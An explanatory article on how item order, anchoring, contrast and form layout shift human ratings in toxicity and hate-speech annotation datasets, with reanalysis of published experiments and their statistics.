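# Order, Anchoring and Contrast Effects in Toxicity and Harm Annotation

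## How harm labels are collected and how context can change them

Toxicity and harm annotation means labeling comments, images or AI-written responses by how hateful, insulting or dangerous they are. Annotators usually go through dozens of items in one sitting, and the rating they give an item can depend on the other items. An insult may look mild after a series of threats but rude after a series of harmless comments. "Order effect", "contrast" and "anchoring" are different forms of this dependence. The idea comes from psychology and survey research. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) recall that swapping two survey questions about abortion changed the opinions people reported, and they ask whether order also affects labels for machine learning.

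### From a pool of items to a label

A team building a harm dataset first samples items from a larger pool. It divides them into batches (the items one annotator judges in one session) and shows each item on a form with one or more questions. Several annotators rate every item, and the team averages their ratings or takes a vote.

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) documents in detail how DIVE, a dataset of harm ratings for AI-generated images, was collected. The team began with a public collection of more than 5,000 prompts, each paired with an image that a model had produced from it. Participants in a public challenge had submitted every pair as unsafe, and five trained safety raters had then checked each one. The team kept 1,000 pairs, preferring those on which the earlier judgments had split most evenly. Each of 637 annotators then received about 50 pairs, one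 at a time, with the image hidden behind a button. Annotators rated how harmful they found each pair and how harmful they thought others would find it, on a five-point scale from "Not at all Harmful" to "Completely Harmful", with an "Unsure" option. Every batch also held five control items, which have known answers and are used to check or train annotators. One paired a prompt for a photo of an Irish dog with a photo of one.

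Sampling determines part of the context in which annotators judge each item. In the original collection, 44% of the pairs had been unanimously rated "unsafe", compared with only 5.5% of the 1,000 pairs that Rastogi and colleagues kept. DIVE's annotators therefore saw far fewer clear-cut unsafe cases than they would have in the original collection. The share of items in a batch that belong to the target category is called its prevalence, and whoever draws the sample sets it, whether or not they consider its effect on annotators.

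The number of ratings collected per item varies widely. DIVE has about 32 per pair. Beck and colleagues used 3,000 tweets in batches of 50, with 15 sets of hate speech and offensive language labels per tweet. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark in which three raters judged whether each model response violated the rules, and the majority decided. Rastogi and colleagues say that safety evaluations usually use three to five ratings.

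The labels have three main uses: training toxicity classifiers and safety filters, giving feedback to language models during training, and scoring how safe a model is. One dataset can serve all three. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had people and AI jointly label 265,000 question-and-answer pairs for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. They used these labels, and preference judgments built on them, to train a filter, fine-tune language models and evaluate other models. Errors can also carry over from one use to another. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, a free toxicity scorer from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that shuts down at the end of 2026. Researchers used its scores to evaluate language models in 61 of the papers, to study online discussion in 50 and to filter training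 text in 29. Hartmann and colleagues argue that when the same tool supplies labels, filters text and scores the finished model, the evaluation misses the tool's errors and rewards models that reproduce them.

### A rating as a sum

A simple equation helps to keep the influences on a rating apart. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the rating that annotator $j$ gives to item $i$:

$$Y_{ij} = \theta_i + \alpha_j + c_{ij} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

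Here $\theta_i$ is the item's own severity, and $\alpha_j$ is annotator severity, the annotator's general tendency to rate more harshly (positive) or more mildly (negative) than others. The term $c_{ij}$ is the effect of the context in which the annotator saw the item. The term $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error, such as a misclick or a lapse in attention.

We can interpret $\theta_i$ as the average rating that the intended population of annotators would give the item across the contexts in which they might see it. This interpretation does not require the item to have a true level of harm, which a mild insult may not have. The context term is then a departure from that average, and the equation does not imply that this departure is a mistake.

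Researchers have used a similar equation on real hate-speech ratings. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) presents a model that combines a comment's score, the difficulty of each survey question, the rater's severity and the threshold for each answer additively on one scale. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applies it to a corpus of 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators. The sign of the severity term is easy to misread when moving between the two equations, because a "severe" rater in the Rasch model has a higher bar for hatefulness and so is *less* likely to call a comment hateful. The model has no context term, so if context shifts ratings, the shift must appear in another part of the model. For example, it could appear in a comment's score when every rater saw it after the same neighbor, or in a rater's severity when that rater's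 batch was unusually mild.

The context term has at least four sources.

An item's position in the batch can affect its label, whatever the neighboring items are. Beck and colleagues point out that annotators may tire and take less care over later items, or may gain experience and label them more accurately. Annotators also have less to compare early items with. In an experiment in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), workers saw five or ten items one by one and had to say which tenth of the set each belonged to, without going back, so they had to place the first item before seeing any others.

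The item or few items just before a text can also shift its rating, which is called a sequential effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) interviewed annotators who had rated texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One thought that after several subjective texts in a row they might have started looking for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective. This is only one annotator's recollection, and it isn't about harm, but it describes well how the effect may feel to an annotator.

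Then there is the mix of the batch as a whole. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) describes earlier statistical models in which workers balance positive and negative labels within a task, or answer according to an implicit ranking of its items. If annotators do either, a mild insult will get a harsher rating in a batch of greetings than in a batch of threats, even where the item just before it is the same. (Range-frequency theory, from psychology, gives this idea a formula.)

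The last source is the form and its scale. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, cite an experiment in which annotators labeled tweets as hate speech and as offensive language. When both questions were on one screen, annotators labeled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. When the questions were on separate screens, they labeled 46.6% as hate speech if that question came first and 39.3% if it came second.

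In practice these sources are hard to separate, because a batch full of threats also makes it likely that the preceding item was a threat. To measure their effects separately, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other constant.

### Contrast, assimilation and anchoring

Suppose an invented comment, "You drive like a drunk goose", has a severity of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 when judged without context. One annotator reads it straight after a death threat, which she rated 10. Another reads it straight after "Good morning, everyone", which he rated 0. If we assume that both annotators are average in strictness and that their ratings contain no random error, any difference between their ratings of the comment comes from context.

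Contrast shifts a judgment away from the context, so the goose comment seems mild next to a death threat and nasty next to a greeting. Assimilation shifts a judgment toward the context. The threat leaves the annotator alert to hostility, so the comment looks worse. Beck and colleagues give everyday examples of both. A very tall person makes others seem shorter (contrast), while an unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical (assimilation).

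Anchoring is a pull toward a number or example that the annotator has seen or used earlier. The first annotator has just given a 10. She starts from there, moves down because this comment is plainly milder, and stops too soon. The second starts from 0, moves up and also stops too soon. If every shift is one point, the ratings come out like this:

| Item just before | Rating under contrast | Rating under anchoring |
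|---|---|---|
| Death threat, rated 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Greeting, rated 0 | 5 | 3 |

In this example anchoring gives the same numbers as assimilation, but assimilation refers to the direction of a shift, whatever its cause, while anchoring refers to a cause. The anchor could be the previous item, a worked example in the guidelines, or the starting position of a slider. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) analyzes a translation-rating task in which the 100-point slider started at its midpoint, a possible anchor for every item in the batch.

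Contrast and anchoring predict opposite errors, so knowing only that order matters is not enough to correct the ratings. Suppose a team assumes contrast and adds a point to every rating that follows a severe item. If its annotators were anchoring instead, the goose comment goes from 5 to 6 and the error doubles. The two effects can also cancel out in averages. If half the annotators contrast and half anchor, the average rating is 4 after both the threat and the greeting, so a study that looks only at averages will find no effect even though every rating is off by a point.

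### Which errors averaging removes

The usual remedy for unreliable ratings is to collect more of them. Averaging over $n$ annotators gives

$$\bar{Y}_i = \theta_i + \bar{\alpha} + \bar{c}_i + \bar{\varepsilon}_i$$

where the bars mark averages over the annotators who rated item $i$. Random errors are independent: one annotator's slip has no connection with another's, so high and low errors tend to cancel, and their typical size in the average falls with the square root of $n$. Annotator severity behaves in the same way when a team draws annotators at random, although with three to five of them a harsh panel is quite possible, and if that panel rates a whole batch it raises every item in it.

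Whether context effects average out depends on the study design. If all annotators see a batch in the same order, they all read the goose comment after the death threat. If contrast lowers their ratings by one point on average and their independent errors have a standard deviation of two points, the standard error of the mean is 1 point with four annotators, 0.5 with 16 and 0.2 with 100. The one-point shift stays the same however many annotators there are. With 100 annotators, the mean would be close to 3, and the error bar would be so narrow that the correct value of 4 would look almost impossible.

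Mathur and colleagues measured a similar effect in the translation ratings, where all workers had scored the same sentences in the same order. Translations scored higher after a good translation than after a poor one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per sentence and 0.12 with the average of 15, so two-thirds of it survived averaging. The size of the gap may not carry over to toxicity ratings, but averaging does not remove an order effect that all annotators share, whatever they are rating. Fixed orders occur in harm annotation too. In the tweet data of Beck and colleagues, each batch kept one order for all its annotators. Mathur and colleagues recommend drawing a separate random order for each annotator, which turns the effect of the preceding item into independent noise. This does not work for the effects of a form that every annotator fills in.

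Errors that annotators share affect majority votes less evenly than averages, with little effect on clear items and a potentially large one on borderline items. *Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical work on groups of problem-solvers, proves that as a committee grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that shared circumstances make individual members more likely to be wrong than right. This hardly matters for a death threat, since no neighboring comment will persuade most annotators that it is harmless. For a borderline comment, however, adding annotators can make the label depend more on context. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a comment toxic in a neutral context, but only 45% would after reading a threat. A panel of three would then label it toxic about 65% of the time in the neutral context and 43% of the time after the threat. With a panel of 101, the figures would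 be roughly 98% and 16%.

Agreement among annotators does not prove that a label is correct. *JABER* (2026), on quality control for labels from humans and AI, attributes agreement to either a correct label or a bias that the annotators share. Presenting items in a fixed order can create a shared bias, and the resulting agreement may look like good work on a reliability statistic.

### When a changed rating is not a mistake

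The context term may reflect useful learning as well as contamination. Annotators who have seen only one item do not yet know what the scale has to cover, and they learn this from the items that follow. Mathur and colleagues found signs of such learning. Among good workers, the coefficient linking a rating to the previous one fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third. They suggest that people were calibrating their scales. If so, an item may get a better rating late in the batch than it would have early on.

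Context can also remind annotators of relevant knowledge. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 annotators to rate ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender on a five-point harm scale. Before rating, some annotators read a short scenario, talked with a chatbot about their own experience of the theme and received a written version of what they had said. This group rated the posts as more harmful than the control group did (3.12 against 2.78 on average) and chose "clearly harmful" more often (17.3% of ratings against 9.5%).

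Munir and colleagues suggest that the conversation may have helped people notice meanings they would otherwise have missed, or that people may have taken it as a sign that the researchers wanted harsher ratings. They favor the first explanation because ratings of the same post varied more after the conversation, whereas training people toward one reading should have made the ratings more alike. But a hint that some people took and others ignored would also spread the ratings out, which weakens this argument. The team also wrote the posts to divide readers, so the effect on ordinary comments is probably smaller.

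Whether a shift counts as an error therefore depends on which context the label is meant to represent. A platform that wants to know how a comment strikes someone scrolling through an ordinary feed has good reason to distrust a rating from an annotator who has just read ten death threats. A team deciding which of several hundred reports to read first may want annotators to judge each report against the others.

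## Five versions of one hate-speech form

The form is the part of an annotator's context that is easiest to vary on purpose, because a team can show the same comments to similar people and change only the screens. Kern and colleagues did this for *Annotation Sensitivity*. They took 3,000 tweets from a public corpus of 25,000, set aside the existing labels and collected new ones from 917 Americans on Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each annotator judged up to 50 tweets, deciding whether they contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. Chance decided which of five layouts an annotator used:

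- **One screen:** the tweet appears with the options "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither", and annotators may choose hate speech and offensive language together.
- **Two screens, hate speech first:** the annotator answers the hate-speech question, then sees the same tweet again with the offensive-language question.
- **Two screens, offensive language first:** the same, with the questions swapped.
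- **Two passes, hate speech first:** the annotator answers the hate-speech question for all 50 tweets, then goes through the same 50 again for offensive language.
- **Two passes, offensive language first:** the same, with the passes swapped.

Three annotators labeled each tweet under each layout, which gave about 9,000 judgments per layout. The team deliberately included many contentious tweets, and earlier annotators had disagreed about 64% of the sample. Layout can most easily change the labels on borderline tweets, so the effects are probably larger here than in an ordinary feed.

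### Label rates

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Annotators used both labels least when both appeared on one screen. They marked hate speech 2.8 percentage points less often and offensive language 7.2 points less often than when the form had two screens and began with hate speech. The second difference amounts to roughly 650 fewer offensive-language labels in 9,000 judgments of the same tweets.

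The hate-speech rate rises as the two questions are separated further. It is about 27% when they share a screen, 28 to 30% when they are on neighboring screens and 32 to 34% when they are asked in separate passes. The offensive-language rate does not show this increase.

Swapping the order of the two questions within a tweet made little difference. Annotators marked hate speech in 29.6% of judgments when that question came first and 28.2% when it came second, and the rate for offensive language barely changed. Kern and colleagues report the hate-speech gap as statistically significant, with a t-value of 5.93. However, the percentages alone would give a t-value of only about 2 if all the labels were independent, and labels from the same annotator are not. Comparing the layouts tweet by tweet could raise that value somewhat, but it seems safer to regard the gap as small and possibly due to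 chance.

The team also checked whether the layouts produced the same labels for individual tweets. They took the majority label for each tweet in each layout and compared layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For offensive language, alpha was 0.63 to 0.66 between the one-screen layout and each of the others, and 0.70 to 0.74 among the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. These values are low, but layout does not explain all of the disagreement. Three new annotators using the same layout would also have differed from the first three, and the study could not measure by how much because no layout had a second panel. Comparing pairs of layouts is more informative, and for offensive language the one-screen layout agreed less with the others than they did with one another.

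### Models trained on each layout

Kern and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model widely used to classify text, separately on the labels from each layout. They trained on 2,250 tweets, tested on 750, and averaged the results over ten runs.

One of their measures was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that a model gets right. Guessing scores 0.5. On test labels pooled from all five layouts, the models trained on one-screen labels scored 0.772 for offensive language, and the others scored between 0.792 and 0.802. For hate speech, scores ranged from 0.681 to 0.704, and the one-screen models ranked fourth of five at 0.690. The one-screen models ranked first for hate speech on ROC-AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive tweet above a random negative one), but only by 0.003.

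The layout used to collect the test labels affected ROC-AUC more than the layout used to collect the training labels. Models did not do best on test labels collected with the layout they were trained on. A plausible reading is that the models learned much the same ranking of tweets from every layout, and that annotators using different layouts differ in the threshold they apply and how consistently they apply it. If so, a classifier can look better or worse than another because of the form used to label the test set.

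Training removed much of the annotators' random error but not the effect of the one-screen layout. On offensive language, models trained on the four split layouts agreed with each other far more than the majority labels had, with alpha between 0.86 and 0.90. Agreement between the one-screen model and the others rose much less, to between 0.68 and 0.75. The gap between the one-screen layout and the rest was about twice as wide in the models' predictions as in the labels, as expected if random errors average out in training but a shift shared by the annotators does not.

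In surveys, people tend to give better answers to a series of yes/no questions than to a select-all-that-apply list, because they consider each option separately. In *Position*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) cite the layout experiment as evidence that this also holds for labeling, since two screens produced more labels and mostly better models than one. Kern and colleagues are more cautious and say that no layout is clearly superior. Their caution seems right, because the test scores measure agreement with other annotators' labels, so a layout that makes people more consistent will score well whether or not their labels are correct. Eckman and her coauthors also acknowledge a known weakness of yes/no questions, which is that some people tend to say "yes" whatever the question, and this habit may have produced some of the extra labels.

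### The puzzle in the 2022 figures

An earlier experiment seemed to show a much larger effect of question order. *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022) reported a hate speech rate of 46.6% when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, a gap of 7.3 points compared with 1.4 in the later experiment. Kern and colleagues, who summarize the results, add that "the converse was true" when the order was switched, which would mean a higher rate of offensive language when annotators answered that question first. But the rate was lower, at 33.8% when the question came first and 35.4% when it came second.

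The explanation probably lies in which annotators saw the second question. In their slides on the experiment, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, Eckman, Beck and colleagues report that 1,007 annotators labeled 20 tweets, and that the two-question versions showed the second question only to some annotators. When hate speech came first, annotators saw the offensive-language question only if they had answered "no". When offensive language came first, they saw the hate-speech question only if they had answered "yes". The one-screen version had annotators choose the best-fitting category in a single question.

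Under these rules, nobody in the offensive-first version could call a tweet hateful without first calling it offensive. At least 39.3% of answers to the offensive-language question must therefore have been "yes", and the reported 33.8% can only be the tweets that annotators found offensive but not hateful. In the other two versions the categories were exclusive anyway. The rates can then be added up:

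| Version | Hate speech | Offensive only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, best category | 41.3% | 40.0% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 82.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 73.1% |

So when offensive language came first, annotators said "yes" to it about 73% of the time. The 33.8% is what remains after the hateful tweets are removed, not the converse of the hate-speech result.

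The filter also let annotators save work. In the hate-first version, answering "yes" ended the questions about a tweet, and annotators labeled more tweets as hate speech than in the single-question version. In the offensive-first version, "no" ended the questions, and fewer tweets received either label. Both shifts favor the answer that ended the questions sooner. Survey researchers call this motivated misreporting, in which respondents learn to answer "no" after noticing that "yes" brings follow-up questions.

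In the five-layout experiment, annotators had to answer both questions regardless of their first answer, and the order effect almost disappeared. This suggests that the filter caused much of the 7.3-point gap, although the two experiments also differed in their tweets and wording. The earlier experiment had only 20 tweets, so a single tweet could move a rate by up to five points.

The study also gave half the annotators a "don't know" option, but fewer than 3% chose it, and it made no difference to the overall distribution of labels. The order of the tweets mattered more than the order of the questions. Annotators labeled the same middle group of tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after less hateful tweets and 33% after more hateful ones. Beck (2025) notes in *Improving Annotation Quality* that annotators whose first language was not English marked significantly fewer tweets as hateful.

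### Why one question affects another

Saving effort cannot explain everything in the five-layout experiment. An earlier question, or one on the same screen, can also change how the annotator interprets a question. The tutorial that all the annotators read was ambiguous about whether a tweet could be both hateful and offensive. It essentially defined offensive language as language that "does not meet the definition" of hate speech, which makes the categories exclusive, but then gave an example of a tweet that contained both. An annotator who sees the two options side by side therefore has some reason to pick only one. Kern and colleagues suggest that showing the options together may lead people to dwell on the difference between them. In a separate pass for hate speech, the annotator sees no milder label and may use "hate speech" for everything they object to.

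This would explain why the hate-speech rate rises as the questions move apart, which fatigue would not. Annotators who did the offensive-language pass first had already judged 50 tweets before the hate-speech question, yet they still marked hate speech more often (31.8%) than annotators who answered the two questions on neighboring screens.

Annotators may also avoid repeating themselves. Someone who has just agreed that a tweet is offensive may feel that calling it hateful as well adds nothing. If so, each label should become rarer when its question comes second. With two screens per tweet, hate speech did become slightly rarer, but offensive language did not (58.5% when first, 58.8% when second). These results show little sign of the effect, though a weak tendency would be hard to detect for offensive language because fewer than a third of those judgments followed a "yes" to hate speech.

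Effort may still account for part of the one-screen result. Annotators could move on after one click, and the hate-speech button came first in the list. If they took the first option that fit, they would miss offensive language but not hate speech. Offensive-language labels did fall more, but hate-speech labels fell too, so stopping early cannot be the whole explanation. Kern and colleagues write that they should have included a sixth layout with the options reversed, which would have tested directly whether annotators stopped early. The public dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, records both answers for every judgment, so anyone can count how often annotators chose both labels. That count alone would not show whether annotators were stopping early or treating the categories as exclusive, since either would make them choose both less often on one screen.

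The signs of tiredness or boredom are clearest in the two-pass layouts. Annotators used both labels less often in the second pass than in the first, by 4.6 points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. In the same data, Beck and colleagues found a related decline over the course of a batch.

These results don't identify the correct layout. If each tweet has one true label, the differences between layouts are errors. If the layouts are equally valid, the choice of layout changes the category, and "hate speech" is a wider category in a separate pass than next to a box for offensive language. Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts in one project. Randomly assigning annotators to layouts would let a team measure the gap and keep the quirks of any single layout from affecting every label. The average would still depend on which layouts the team chose.

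### Asking annotators about themselves first

Asking annotators about themselves can also shift the ratings that follow. In a study by Munir and colleagues, 60 annotators talked about their own experience and 44 did not. Those who did then gave ambiguous posts higher harm ratings (3.12 against 2.78 on a five-point scale). The researchers recruited about half of each group for personal experience relevant to the posts, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. Everyone rated ten posts in a fixed order and wrote at least 50 words explaining each rating.

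The 60 participants first described their connection to the topic and read a short story about a public dispute. The chatbot then asked them up to five questions and wrote a first-person account of their answers (174 words on average), which they could reopen while rating. The comparison group skipped the story, the chatbot and the written account, and described their connection to the topic only after rating.

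Ratings rose for 25 of the 30 posts. The difference was statistically significant when each annotator counted once (p = 0.029), which is the right test because ratings by the same person are related, but the result is modest and the sample is small. More than half the annotators worked on the immigration posts, and the team was still adjusting the procedure while it collected those data. The uneven split of annotators does not seem to have produced the overall rise, since the published averages imply an increase from about 2.75 to 3.09 on immigration posts alone.

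The main evidence for better information is what annotators wrote. In a sample of 240 explanations, those who had talked about their experience cited personal events, membership of a group or familiar patterns of hostile speech in 50.8% of cases, against 20.8% in the comparison group. They relied on the literal wording alone much less often (12.5% against 40.8%). The conversation hardly changed the average rating for posts about gender (2.94 to 2.88), but the ratings spread out, as some people became stricter and others more lenient. If annotators had only been trying to please researchers who seemed to want high ratings, that average should have risen too.

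Other results cast some doubt on that reading. The rise was larger among people without the relevant experience (0.40 points) than among people with it (0.28). Munir and colleagues found that people without it often drew on something else, such as class or where they had grown up. This may be real knowledge, but growing up in a small town does not obviously help someone judge how an anti-immigrant post affects immigrants. In a sample of 12 of the chatbot's accounts, five also contained something that the participant's answers did not support.

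Whether the conversation improved the ratings of annotators without direct experience depends on whether the standard is the first reaction of those with experience or their considered one. Without the conversation, annotators with the relevant experience gave an average rating of 2.88, and those without it gave 2.68. After the conversation, the averages were 3.16 and 3.08. The average for annotators without experience thus went from 0.20 below the experienced group's unprompted rating to 0.20 above it, but was only 0.08 below that group's rating after the same conversation. Each of these averages comes from only 22 to 30 people.

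The higher ratings may well be better if the dataset is meant to record considered judgments by people who have thought about their own position. But if it is meant to record how readers ordinarily react, the preparation distorts the ratings, and mixing prepared and unprepared annotators would create rating differences between posts that are unrelated to their content.

The story itself may also have raised the harm ratings. In the religion version, a bakery celebrates a minority holiday, a prominent local figure attacks it for this, and the figure's followers flood its page with hostile reviews. Ratings for posts about religion rose the most, from 2.53 to 3.33. Reading about hostility toward a religious group could make later remarks about religion look more hostile, even without personal memories. A third group that read the story and then chatted about something neutral would show how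 much of the rise came from the story.

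## Fewer hate-speech labels late in the batch

The five-layout data also record each tweet's position in its batch, which Beck and colleagues used to test whether position affects annotators' judgments. They analyzed 44,550 annotations of the 3,000 tweets by 908 annotators. The share of tweets labeled as hate speech fell over the batch, as did the share labeled as offensive. The team had divided the tweets into batches of 50 at random and put each batch in a random order, so both shares should have stayed about the same if position made no difference.

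### The size of the decline

To measure the decline, Beck and colleagues fitted a linear probability model, which is an ordinary regression line through answers coded 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

$$Y_{ij} = a + b\,p_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if annotator $j$ labeled tweet $i$ as hate speech, and $p_i$ is the tweet's place in the batch, from 1 to 50. The slope $b$ is the change in the probability of a hate-speech label from one place to the next, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the label.

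The slope was −0.00057 for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language. Over the 49 steps from the first tweet to the fiftieth, the fitted rate falls by 2.8 percentage points for hate speech, from about 31.4% to 28.6%, and by 4.4 points for offensive language (Beck and colleagues give 4.5). A single annotator would hardly notice the drop for hate speech, which amounts to 0.7 fewer labels in a batch of 50 than if the rate had stayed at its starting level.

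The slopes stayed about the same when the team controlled separately for annotator, layout and batch. Controlling for annotator is useful because some people stopped before the fiftieth tweet, and those who continued might have been more lenient from the start.

By layout, the drop from first to fiftieth tweet looks like this, in percentage points, with an asterisk where the published test gives p < 0.05:

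| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| One screen | 1.9 | 5.9* |
| Two screens, hate speech first | 1.5 | 5.3* |
| Two screens, offensive language first | 3.4* | 6.8* |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Two passes, offensive language first | 5.8* | 3.2 |

All ten slopes are negative, but only five are significant. *Effects of Training Data Collection Methods* (Ma, Beck and colleagues, 2024), a conference abstract by the same team, reports a negative correlation "across all five experimental conditions". This is true of the direction but suggests stronger evidence than the tests provide. For hate speech, the two significant slopes are in the layouts that asked about offensive language first. Beck and colleagues considered whether the earlier question caused the decline, but the results for offensive language do not show a matching pattern.

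Annotators often label far more than 50 items, and the team suspects that the effect could then be larger. It may be, but the decline must flatten at some point, because at the same slope the hate-speech rate would be close to zero after 500 tweets.

### How certain the slopes are

The published standard errors are 0.00015 for hate speech and 0.00016 for offensive language. This puts the slopes 3.8 and 5.6 standard errors from zero, which would normally leave little doubt. However, these are the errors one gets by treating all 44,550 annotations as independent. A yes/no answer with a rate of 30% has a standard deviation of 0.46, and the places 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of 14.4, so

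$$\text{SE} = \frac{0.46}{14.4 \times \sqrt{44{,}550}} \approx 0.00015$$

The same formula gives 0.00016 for offensive language.

The annotations are not independent in the way this test needs. All the annotators of a batch saw it in the same order, so chance gave each tweet its place only once, and about 15 people then judged it there. If a vicious tweet happened to land in third place, it raised the early hate-speech rate 15 times over. In the terms of the equation above, the tweet's own severity is part of $e_{ij}$, and all its annotators share it. (Strict or lenient annotators are less of a problem, because nearly all of them labeled tweets at every place.)

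The standard correction multiplies the error by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of labels per tweet and $\rho$ is the correlation between two labels of the same tweet. Beck and colleagues do not report $\rho$, so what follows is an illustrative calculation with an assumed value. With 14.85 labels per tweet and a correlation of 0.3, the errors grow by a factor of 2.3. The hate-speech slope is then only 1.7 standard errors from zero (p of about 0.1), and its 95% interval runs from a drop of about six points to a rise of half a point. The slope for offensive language is 2.5 standard errors from zero (p of about 0.01).

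The agreement between layouts in *Annotation Sensitivity* gives a rough check on the assumed correlation of 0.3. For majority labels, alpha averages 0.53 for hate speech and 0.69 for offensive language. Working back from panels of three to single annotators gives a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 for hate speech and 0.4 to 0.55 for offensive language, depending on the method. The hate-speech slope stops being significant at the 5% level once the correlation passes about 0.2, and the offensive-language slope at about 0.5. So the hate-speech slope is probably not clearly different from zero, and the offensive-language slope is borderline.

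The decline may still be real, and 2.8 points remains the best single estimate for hate speech. But even if position had no effect, the chance ordering of the tweets would typically tilt the hate-speech line up or down by about 1.5 points. Controlling for batch, layout or annotator does not remove this chance variation, and controlling for the tweet is impossible because each tweet appears in only one position. Beck and colleagues mention that a failure in the randomization might explain the downward slopes, but a fair shuffle can also put the nastier tweets early.

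This also makes it less impressive that all ten slopes point downward. The five layouts used the same tweets in the same positions, so they shared any chance effect of tweet order. Differences between layouts are more informative because that shared effect cancels out. Offensive-language labels fell by 6.8 points in one two-screen layout and by 0.8 in one two-pass layout, a gap of close to three standard errors by the same rough method. This is the largest of ten possible gaps, and the standard error would be larger if some annotators drift faster than others. Still, it is some evidence that annotators' behavior changed over the batch in at least one layout.

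The public dataset, *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2*, allows a quick further test of the luck explanation. It lists how many people labeled each tweet as hateful or offensive in the original corpus. They did so before the team made the batches, so a tweet's position in its batch cannot have influenced their labels. If those labels also become rarer from place 1 to place 50, the batches happened to begin with more hateful or offensive tweets.

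Nobody seems to have published this check, or any other reanalysis by position. In a 2025 dissertation, Beck restates the decline as significant but small. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, reused the human ratings, but to compare layouts with one another and with labels from language models. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which sets out a statistical framework for human labels, leaves order effects to future work. *Who and What?* (2026), which examines why annotators disagree about offensive and hateful language, cites the order effect and acknowledges that its analysis does not account for it.

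### Fatigue and boredom

If annotators did become less likely to use the labels, the first explanation that comes to mind is fatigue. Survey respondents take more shortcuts as a questionnaire goes on, settling for answers that are good enough.

But carelessness alone would not produce this result. An annotator clicking at random would say "yes" half the time, which would raise the hate-speech rate from 30%. Since both rates fell, tired annotators must have drifted toward "no". They might do this if they skimmed the tweets and missed implied hostility. The decline should then be steeper for veiled insults than for open slurs. Annotators should also speed up, give the same answer several times in a row and agree less with one another, and a break should restore the original rate.

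Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found several of these signs in a much longer task. Three native speakers of Setswana labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative or neutral (two other options were rarely used), mostly in batches of 500. The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

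However, the timing does not suggest that tired annotators were simply rushing. They sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had leveled off. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the annotators had labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the growing gaps with university deadlines. Near-perfect agreement within a minute might also mean that the annotators were working side by side, which would have inflated the early figures. Either way, the annotators were labeling sentiment over weeks, so the results provide little evidence about whether people tire within 50 tweets.

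Boredom should have similar effects, but it depends more on monotony than on effort, so switching to a different task should help as much as resting. The public tweet data could provide some evidence about boredom, since annotators reported afterwards whether they had found the task boring or repetitive. Annotators within a batch saw the same tweets in the same order, so if the bored ones show a steeper decline, the tweets cannot be the reason. However, the dataset gives only the total time each person spent, so it cannot show whether anyone sped up along the way.

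### Learning and getting used to it

Annotators may also label fewer tweets as hate speech because they get better at the task. A beginner might flag every tweet with a swear word, then gradually apply the tutorial's definition, which limits hate speech to hatred or humiliation aimed at a group or its members. If learning is the cause, most of the change should come early and agreement should rise, the opposite of what we would expect from fatigue. But learning could also increase the number of hate-speech labels, because annotators who missed coded insults at first would learn to recognize them.

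Another possibility is habituation, in which people react less strongly to offensive language after reading a lot of it. *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018) combined two national surveys with an experiment. According to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarizes research for reporters, 39 white Polish undergraduates in the experiment read hateful comments from an online forum, while 36 others read harmless ones. Both groups then rated the hateful comments, and those who had already read them found them significantly less offensive.

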